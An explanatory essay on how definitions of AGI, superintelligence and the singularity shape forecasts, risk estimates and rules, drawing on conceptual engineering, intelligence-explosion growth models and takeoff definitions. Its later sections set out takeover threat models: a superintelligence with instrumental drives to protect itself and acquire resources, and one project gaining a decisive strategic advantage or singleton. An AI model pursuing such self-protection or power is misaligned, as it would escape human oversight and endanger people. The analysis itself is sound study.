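# How definitions of transformative AI shape forecasts, risk estimates and policy choices

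## What a definition does, and how to judge one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Other terms for what advanced AI may become include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks; superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest; and the technological singularity, a supposed point beyond which AI-driven change becomes too fast to predict or control in familiar ways. Forecasters estimate when these developments will arrive, and risk researchers estimate how likely they are to lead to catastrophe. Companies and legislatures write some of the terms into contracts and laws. But the terms refer to different events, and two people who use the same term often mean different things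 by it.

Take an imagined case. Two colleagues, Mara and Tom, have spent a month testing an AI system. It writes good software, passes professional exams in law and medicine, and finishes most desk tasks that would take a skilled person a day. It does not improve at a job over months as a new employee does, and it cannot reliably run a small business for a year. Mara and Tom agree on all of this, down to the individual test scores. Mara says that AGI has arrived, because the system does most desk work about as well as a competent professional. Tom says that it has not, because an AGI would have to learn and hold any job that a person can. They could go on testing for another year without getting any closer. (People argued over the same question, whether AGI had arrived, in public in September 2026.)

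Thomasson's *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* gives the more everyday example of the argument at every Olympics over whether air pistol is really a sport. Everyone in that argument may be right about what the competitors do and how they train. Pointing out that the people arguing use "sport" differently doesn't help, because their disagreement is about how people should use the word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Such disputes often matter in practice. If Mara's employer has signed a contract that ends on the day AGI arrives, her argument with Tom over what counts as AGI has financial consequences.

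### Forecasts, risk estimates and rules

People want a term like AGI for at least three jobs, and Mara and Tom have not said which one they have in mind.

A forecaster needs the term to name an event that people can later confirm did or did not happen. The stated condition that decides this is the resolution criterion. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A definition used for forecasting can be narrow, even a little arbitrary, as long as everyone reads the criterion the same way before the outcome is known.

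A risk researcher wants to know how likely a catastrophe is if somebody builds AGI. This is a conditional probability, written P(catastrophe | AGI). For this purpose, the definition of AGI should cover the situations in which the harm could occur. It matters much less whether an outsider could tell exactly when the condition was met. Including the harm itself would make the definition useless for this purpose. If "AGI" meant AI that has escaped human control, a high P(catastrophe | AGI) would be unsurprising, because the definition would already assume much of the harm.

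A contract or law needs a trigger. A court or agency must be able to establish, from evidence it can get, that the condition holds while the obligation is still useful. It must also deal with parties who will arrange their affairs to just meet or just avoid the condition, whichever suits them.

A definition that suits one of these jobs can fail at another. "A change as large as the industrial revolution" is a reasonable way to describe what is at stake, but it would not work as a trigger for a safety rule, because nobody could confirm the change until it was well under way. Officials can apply a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before the model is released. But that number is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so a risk estimate for all models above the threshold would lump harmless systems with dangerous ones. A score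 of 90% on a published exam makes a clear forecasting question, but using it as a legal trigger would give developers a reason to keep their models' scores just below 90%.

Definitions outside AI also serve different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives examples: a commission defining a border may want precision, a supreme court defining "citizen" may want fairness, a chemist defining gold may want accuracy, and a mathematician defining "group" may want fruitfulness. A criticism that fits the commission's definition may therefore be irrelevant to the chemist's.

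### Concepts as things to build and repair

Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. The best-known procedure is older than the name. Rudolf Carnap, a logician and philosopher of science, set it out in most detail in 1950 and called it explication. It replaces a concept that is too vague for some purpose, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. According to De Benedetto (2023), Carnap asked the explicator to clarify the old concept informally, by giving some clear instances and non-instances, before proposing a new one. For example, when the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true", he meant the word as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "a true friend".

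Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) works through Carnap's own example, which replaces "warmer", as people judge it by feel, with temperature. The new concept is similar to the old one, because what feels warmer has the higher temperature in most cases. It is exact, because thermometers supply rules for applying it. It is fruitful, because it figures in general laws such as the ideal gas law. It is simple, because the rules and the laws are short, though Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that had already done well on the other three criteria.

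The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports Arne Naess's proposal for comparing the exactness of expressions, with which Carnap sympathised. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if its admissible readings are some, but not all, of the other's. By that measure, "AI that does most desk work as well as a competent professional" is more precise than "human-level AI" because it excludes some things people mean by the looser phrase and adds no new meanings.

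When the criteria conflicted, Carnap was willing to give up some similarity. Common speech once counted whales as fish. Biologists excluded them because far more holds true of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills than of everything that swims in the sea. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, after finding several bodies much like Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive. The International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto. The vote changed nothing about Pluto itself, but it settled how astronomers would classify similar objects they found later.

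Carnap would judge the union's definition by how well it served its purpose, not by whether it was correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that an explicatum can be better or worse for a purpose but never simply correct, and that the same word can have several explications. Carnap's work on confirmation shows what happens when people fail to keep them apart. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now probable, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that E has raised the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 1% to 10% makes it ten times as probable but still improbable. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every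 other, which is absurd. Carnap traced the absurdity to combining principles about high probability with principles about raised probability. An argument about AGI can go wrong in the same way if it takes one premise from people who talk like Mara and another from people who talk like Tom, and the error is harder to notice when the conclusion isn't obviously absurd.

Carnap had the sciences in mind. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) made purpose the central question and applied it outside the sciences. Someone who asks "What is X?" may want an account of the concept we already have. They may want to know what kind of thing, if any, our use of the word tracks. Or they may want to know what the concept is for, and which concept would serve that purpose best. Haslanger took this third approach to gender and race because she wanted effective tools against injustice, and she said that other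 purposes might call for other definitions. Anyone writing a forecasting question or a statute also needs the third kind of answer, although "What is AGI, really?" sounds like a request for one of the first two.

A definition serves its purpose by setting rules for using a word. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, treats words as artifacts, like forks, with functions and norms for their use. Some of these norms are entry rules for when one may apply the word, and others are exit rules for what one may infer or do after applying it. The stricter entry rule for "fish" let biologists infer how a creature breathes and reproduces from the fact that it is a fish. Marriage reforms loosened an entry rule by dropping the requirement of one man and one woman, but kept the thousands of legal rights that come with the word. Mara and Tom are arguing over an entry rule, but most people care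 about what follows from applying the word, such as when a payment falls due or a safety obligation begins.

Thomasson also lists the situations in which a concept needs work, each with its own measure of success. The concept may lead to paradox, fail at its function, or have a function that we should not want served. There may also be a new purpose that no existing concept serves. Her example of failure is the concept of death, which artificial respiration and organ transplants have made too imprecise for the doctors and heirs who rely on it. "Human-level" is arguably in the same position. It was precise enough while no machine came close, but it became a problem when systems surpassed people at some tasks and remained behind at others.

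Chalmers adds that anyone dissatisfied with such a term must choose whether to repair an old concept or build a new one, and whether to attach the result to an old word or a new one. An old word can have associations and legal roles that a new one lacks, which is why campaigners wanted "marriage" rather than "civil union". But old words also cause confusion when several meanings circulate at once, and it is hard to change how people use them. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, interprets Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation, as a redesign of "intelligence" that gave no authority to earlier usage. Every new definition of AGI likewise gives a new meaning to an existing term, whereas "transformative AI" is a new phrase. Chalmers often prefers to keep old and new concepts for different roles, and he holds that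 a concept matters because of the claims people can make with it. He is cautious about the prospects of persuading others to adopt a new meaning. He remarks that perhaps fifty people in the world work on conceptual engineering, and that even a speaker with many of them in the room would have no great chance of changing what they mean by that term, which has far fewer users than "AGI".

### Does a new definition change the subject?

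The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made the main objection in 1963. Giving an exact scientific substitute to someone puzzled by an everyday concept, he wrote, is like handing a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. To lay down rules for the new concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

Pinder argues that there is more to Strawson's view than the slogan. Strawson held that concepts fit the purposes for which people use them, and that law courts, kitchens and novels have purposes that science does not share, so a scientific concept cannot simply take over there. He also held that solving a puzzle means showing what misled us. For example, we may wonder whether an object that feels warm to one man and cold to another is really neither. A thermometer reading gives us a way of talking in which that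 question never comes up, but it does not answer the question.

For example, a mother might ask whether AI will soon be able to do the work her children are training for, and a forecaster might give her the median date for AI reaching a certain score on a benchmark. The forecast may be excellent, but it doesn't answer her question.

Carnap replied that many problems framed in ordinary language exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that restating them in a more exact language shows them to be confusions. This works quite well for Mara and Tom. Once each has defined "AGI", little is left of the question of whether AGI has *really* arrived. The reply doesn't help the mother, because her question is real even though it is vague.

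Haslanger's answer fits the mother's case better. Everyday concepts are vague enough to be stretched, and she suggests that a shift in meaning is warranted if the term keeps its central functions, for instance if it still helps to organise or explain the core phenomena for which people used it. She adds a political condition, which concerns whom the change affects and whether its aims are acceptable. By the functional test, the forecaster has stayed on the subject if the mother can learn something about jobs from the benchmark score. Chalmers is more relaxed about changing the subject. In his view, people who introduce a new concept under a new word can admit that they have moved to a different subject that is also interesting. The old concept need not disappear, either. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, denies that Carnap ever thought an explicandum loses all importance once someone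 has explicated it.

Strawson also posed a dilemma. To show that an explicatum is worth having, one must relate it to the concept it replaces, which requires a firm grasp of the old concept. But someone who already has that grasp has little reason to adopt a new concept. This objection seems weaker than his original charge, because astronomers could see that their new definition of "planet" kept Jupiter and the other clear cases without having an exact account of the old concept.

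Pinder concludes that Strawson's critique, fully stated, survives the replies made to it so far. It applies more narrowly to definitions of advanced AI, when someone proves or predicts something about the new concept but reports it under the old name, for example by presenting a forecast date for reaching a benchmark score as a date for AGI. Unless an argument connects the two, such as evidence that systems which reach the score also do the jobs expected of AGI, the result is about a different subject.

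Some disputes might persist even if everybody stated their definitions. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, illustrates this with an invented game that has no points, judges or end of season. Each team bowls in its own style, such as for speed or swerve, and its supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. The teams are competing for the same title, rather than playing different games, if they all derive their styles from a common exemplar whose play they all acknowledge. Gallie was thinking of art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He calls a concept essentially contested when applying it credits someone with a valued achievement, when people can reasonably rank the parts of that achievement in different orders, and when new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody could predict. Each party must also recognise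 that others contest its use of the concept, and have some appreciation of their criteria. AGI fits much of this description. Calling a system AGI credits its builders with a valued achievement, people weight breadth, autonomy and learning differently, and the human mind could serve as the exemplar. It is a less pure case than democracy, because many users want the word only for a forecasting question or a contract clause and would happily accept a stipulated definition. Gallie's account gives them no reason to refuse one, but it does suggest that the wider public will not adopt it.

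### Three assumptions, and a test for them

Three assumptions in particular often accompany definitions of advanced AI, sometimes in the wording and sometimes only in what people infer from it.

To assume speed is to assume that takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI, is short, perhaps weeks or months. Unipolarity means that one system or actor holds decisive power. The limiting case is a singleton, in which there is a single decision-making body at the top. Agency means pursuing goals over time by planning and acting, as opposed to answering requests or doing bounded tasks. An agent may pursue goals set by its user, so it need not have goals of its own.

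A definition contains one of these assumptions only if nothing could satisfy the definition while the assumption is false. If something could, someone has added the assumption, and it needs its own argument.

The idea behind the test resembles a criterion in logic called conservativeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition that merely assigns a meaning to a term should not enable anyone to establish essentially new claims. Formally, if a sentence without the new term can be proved using the definition, it must also be provable without the definition. The encyclopedia's example is the made-up word "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. This definition makes it certain that raimexes are rational, but it doesn't help settle whether they are kind or whether there are any in Peru.

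Mara defined AGI as AI that does most desk work about as well as a competent professional. This definition doesn't imply speed, because such a system could exist for thirty years with nothing much better coming after it. It doesn't imply unipolarity, because twenty companies in ten countries could sell equally good systems. It doesn't imply agency either, because a great deal of desk work comes in pieces, such as a contract to translate or a set of accounts to check, and a system could do most of it on request while people decided what to do next.

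Tom's definition requires more than Mara's. His AGI must be able to learn and hold any job that a person can. The conclusions about speed and unipolarity are the same as for Mara's definition. Unlike Mara, Tom can infer agency, because nobody can run a building site or a sales department for a year without pursuing goals, making plans and acting on them. He cannot infer that the system's goals conflict with its employer's, because an obedient site manager would also satisfy his definition.

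"Could" in the test means that the case is coherent, however unlikely. An added assumption may still be true and well supported. Someone might argue, for example, that AI able to do most desk work would soon be doing AI research and that rapid improvement would follow. That conclusion rests on premises about the world that people can check, rather than on the meaning of the word.

Writing the assumption into the definition does not save the trouble either. Adding a condition to a definition never makes the event it names more likely, and usually makes it less likely, because the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A. The effect on a risk estimate can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thinks AI of Mara's kind has a 25% chance of leading to dominance by one actor, and that the probability of catastrophe is 30% with dominance and 2% without it.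 Her probability of catastrophe given such AI is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 9%. A colleague who accepts the same figures but defines "AGI" to include dominance will report a 30% probability of catastrophe given AGI.

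## The singularity and the intelligence explosion: speed as part of the definition

People usually expect a technological singularity to be fast, but only some definitions require speed. Writers have used "singularity" to mean machines designing ever better machines, a limit on what people can foresee, or a period of extremely rapid change.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of machines designing machines came first. In the 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine "good enough" for people to put it to work designing an even better one, at which point an "explosion" would clearly occur. In a better-known 1965 article, he described a more capable machine, an ultraintelligent one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent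 machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't mention time. Suppose each generation of machines takes forty years to produce the next, because every design requires new kinds of factory. Each machine would still design a better one, and after two centuries human intelligence would be far behind. Good's reasoning would still hold, though few people would call the result an explosion. Good inferred the speed, or perhaps took it for granted. He didn't need to assume agency either, since in the 1959 version people give the machine its task. That version also requires much less of the first machine, which could be excellent at designing machines and hopeless at law. Most recent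 research on intelligence explosions concerns this narrower kind of loop, in which AI does AI research.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its meaning as a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall across the future". He saw the event as essentially the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He inferred speed from this, reasoning that progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would be much faster and would produce still more intelligent beings on a still shorter timescale. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

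Being unpredictable is different from being fast. Nobody in 1450 could have foreseen what printing would do to European religion over the next two centuries, whereas an epidemic that doubles every three days can be easy to predict for a while. Vinge's definition is also hard for forecasters and risk researchers to use, because it provides no clear sign that the event has happened, and anyone who takes it literally has to give up on estimating what happens afterwards.

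The inventor Ray Kurzweil made speed part of the definition. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he defined the Singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, similarly describes a period when change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Machines that took forty years to produce each new generation would not meet this definition. Kurzweil argues that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, that successful technologies attract more resources, and that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits. He concludes that technology grows exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising.

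Kurzweil adds that growth rates will stay finite, and he places the explosive phase just after the "knee of the curve". But an exponential curve has no knee. If something doubles every year, a ten-year graph seems to turn upwards around year seven, while a twenty-year graph looks flat there and seems to turn upwards around year seventeen. The shape of the curve therefore can't determine the date of the Singularity. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructs his date of 2045 as resting largely on extrapolated hardware trends and a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

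By 2024 Kurzweil had changed his definition. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he uses "singularity" to mean our merging with AI, when virtual neurons in the cloud will give our brains millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He still expects it around 2045. Anyone who checks the forecast then will have to decide whether to look for extremely rapid change or for people with AI connected to their brains, and could easily find one without the other.

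### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's loop as the core meaning of the word and set out the argument for it in premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

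1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, the world will have AI++ before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers defines the term more narrowly than "anything that would prevent a singularity", because that definition would make the conclusion almost trivial. He considers a lack of motivation, including deliberate prevention, the most likely defeater.

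Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. His conclusion would therefore be true even if AI+ came thirty years after AI and AI++ thirty years after that. He expected something faster, but his argument doesn't depend on it. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries on the article, defines a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence". Taking sixty years to get from AI to AI++ would be consistent with the 2010 argument but arguably too slow to meet this definition.

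Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the step from AI to AI+, he relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but brain emulation doesn't, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. A critic could resist this premise by saying that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what we can create, though Chalmers finds little reason to believe this.

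Diminishing returns, which critics sometimes raise here, are a bigger threat to the step from AI+ to AI++. That step relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers a case where the thesis fails: a system designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next system 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no system in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

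A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to classify because, as Chalmers notes, the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and resource limits could fall on either side of it. If they count as defeaters, a critic could accept all of his premises and still expect no explosion, because AI+ would be able to design its successors but lack the hardware to test them.

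### The growth equation

The outcomes of such a loop can be compared with a simple equation:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the level of AI capability on some stated scale, t is time in years, c is a positive constant, and p captures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate, c·I^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as I rises, so growth is slower than exponential. If p = 1, the growth rate stays at c and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with I. Starting from a level I0, the solution is then

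I^(1−p) = I0^(1−p) − c(p−1)t

The left side shrinks towards zero as I grows without limit. I therefore becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero, at

t∗ = I0^(1−p) / (c(p−1))

If I0 = 1 and c = 0.5, capability starts out growing at 50% a year in every case. With p = 0.5, the solution is (1 + t/4)². With p = 1, it is e^(t/2). With p = 1.5, it is 1/(1 − t/4)², and t∗ is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years.

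| | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 12.25 |
| p = 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 | 148 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | infinite at year 4 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so p cannot stay above 1 forever, but the equation can still describe the years before physical limits take over. Early data may not reveal which of the three cases in the table applies, because after two years they are still within a factor of two of each other.

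The value of p depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. If I grows as e^(t/2), its logarithm rises in a straight line, which corresponds to p = 0. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale before they can ask about p. Defining "intelligence explosion" as growth with p above 1 then gives them something to look for, but only evidence about AI research can show whether it will happen. Even if everyone agrees that I stands for the number of expert researchers whose work AI could do, whether p is 0.9 or 1.1 depends on how hard the next improvements are to find.

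### Estimates of returns to research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive p from quantities that economists try to measure. They write software quality as A and effective research labour as E, with

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

The exponent λ reflects how much extra labour helps, and β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting kA for E gives dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, exceeds 1.

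Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p about 1.39. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Infinitely many such doublings would take only about 19 months in total, so the forecast ends shortly before software quality becomes infinite in the model. Chan and colleagues warn that such models may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour, since economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year.

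The estimates of r are uncertain for other reasons too. They measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently the models run. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help far more at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips. This would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of authors on papers as a rough proxy for research labour, which could bias their estimates in either direction.

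Even a high r might not be enough for an explosion if research depends on experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analyse this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their crucial parameter, σ, measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to build on each other so strongly that even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. If σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data weigh against an explosion if experiments need computing power that grows in step with the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Training runs that last three months or more could also slow the loop.

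Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions treating research labour as a single quantity, since this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from the output it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations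 with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, either of which could prevent a predicted explosion.

These two papers define an intelligence explosion differently. Tadepalli requires the growth rate of AI technology to keep rising as the technology improves, without additional chips or human staff. In his model, this is equivalent to technology becoming infinite in finite time, but he sets no deadline. Chan and colleagues require years of progress to fit into months or less, and they acknowledge that a precise rule for telling whether this has happened still has to be worked out. The difference matters when returns are only slightly above 1. Suppose r is 1.07 and β is 1, so that p is 1.07, and the first doubling again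 takes 4.5 months. Progress would then take about seven years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months. This scenario would meet Tadepalli's definition from the beginning but would not meet Chan and colleagues' definition for years.

### Fast and slow takeoff

People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast may be measuring it differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the order of economic events instead. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

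Suppose AI systems that fall short of human level in a few important ways spread through the economy, and world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, growing about 19% a year compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. In 2035 a laboratory closes the remaining gaps, and its system goes from human level to superintelligence in three days. World output then doubles during 2036. This is a fast takeoff under Bostrom's definition because the transition took days, but a slow one under Christiano's because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

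Takeoff could also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. This would happen if a laboratory took twenty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, kept its systems out of the economy throughout, and then released them all at once, sending world output straight from 3% annual growth to doubling in a year.

Growth heading for infinity can still be slow in Christiano's sense. If world output followed the growth equation with p = 1.5, and its first doubling took 23 years, later doublings would take about 16, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1.4 and 1 years. The economy would pass through a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling. Christiano's measure is useful for judging whether large economic changes will give some warning. Bostrom's is more useful for judging how long people would have to react once a system reached human level, or whether one project could gain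 a decisive lead in that time.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about an intelligence explosion in an autumn 2023 survey. The question presented an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance", defined as 41–60%, that the argument was broadly correct. The median was the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Because the question combines the feedback loop with a five-year deadline, someone who believed in the loop but expected it to take fifteen years had no clear way to answer. The question also concerns technological progress in general, not the intelligence of AI systems.

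Other questions asked about the two separately, over fixed periods after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For AI becoming vastly better than humans, the medians were 10% and 60%. A takeoff lasting days would fall within the two-year period, so the median respondent could not consistently have given it more than a 10% chance. These answers predate the rapid automation of AI companies' own work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

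## Superintelligence: far beyond human, but one agent or many?

The 2023 survey asked about AI that is vastly better than humans, which would be a superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, which most writers use, a superintelligence need not be a single machine, have aims of its own, appear suddenly or take control, although people often picture it that way.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in practically every field, from science to social skills. The definition allows for a single computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but Bostrom denied that they are intellects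 and noted that they are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes the definition from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which says "virtually all domains of interest" instead of "practically every field".

The book distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives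 the example of finding a fact online. A person working ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so all three could do the same tasks in the long run.

A collective superintelligence has to outperform existing systems, including today's scientific community, so that community cannot be one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise treats corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

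### What people add to it

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how quickly it must be developed. If laboratories improved their systems by a few percent a year and far surpassed the best humans in 2150, they would have built a superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. Even a speed superintelligence, which thinks fast, could take a century to develop. Bostrom does predict "explosive progress" in science and technology in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but as a result of the system's superhuman efficiency at research, not as part of the definition.

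The definition also does not imply unipolarity. It allows a superintelligence to have many parts, and it allows many superintelligences to exist at once, each run by a different company.

Agency is harder to separate from superintelligence. If the domains of interest include running a company for a year, then a superintelligence must be able to pursue goals over time, like Tom's AGI. If they include only the intellectual side of that work, a system could qualify by answering questions. It would produce a better plan for running the company than any executive could, but wouldn't carry it out. On either reading, all its goals could come from its users.

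Bostrom therefore needs further premises to conclude that a superintelligence is likely to have dangerous goals. One is his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Another is that many different final goals would give an agent the same reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues from the orthogonality thesis that a highly intelligent system can also serve a small goal, such as translating a letter in ten seconds, which gives it no reason to acquire anything.

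Some writers include self-improvement in the definition of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define it as "recursively self-improving" high-level machine intelligence and credit Bostrom's book. By their definition, a system far better than people at everything would not be a superintelligence if its developers never let it work on its own successors. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. Their own definition of ultraintelligence includes the capacity to improve its own architecture, which Good's definition does not mention.

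Drexler raises a different objection, that the standard definition measures competence, while "intelligence" often means the capacity to learn. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert for solving hard problems, which the expert could still do without being able to form long-term memories. Developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system and then release copies that learn nothing further. Such a system might be superhuman at every existing job but never master a new one. Unless learning counts as one of the domains of interest, the system would meet the standard definition of superintelligence but not Tom's definition of AGI.

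### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton, with its single decision-making agency at the highest level, could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be one. So could a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The argument that AI will lead to a singleton has four premises:

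1. One project reaches very advanced AI ahead of its rivals.
2. Its lead grows before they can catch up.
3. The lead gives it decisive power over everyone else.
4. The system, or whoever controls it, acts as one.

Bostrom's name for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world is a decisive strategic advantage.

Some project will be first, so the dispute is over how far ahead it will get. Drexler, who doubts most of this argument, accepts that rapid progress driven by a company's private tools could open wide gaps between competitors. But many organisations do AI research, and they hire from one another and read much of the same work. Drexler finds it hard to imagine any one system having more AI capability than the rest of the world combined.

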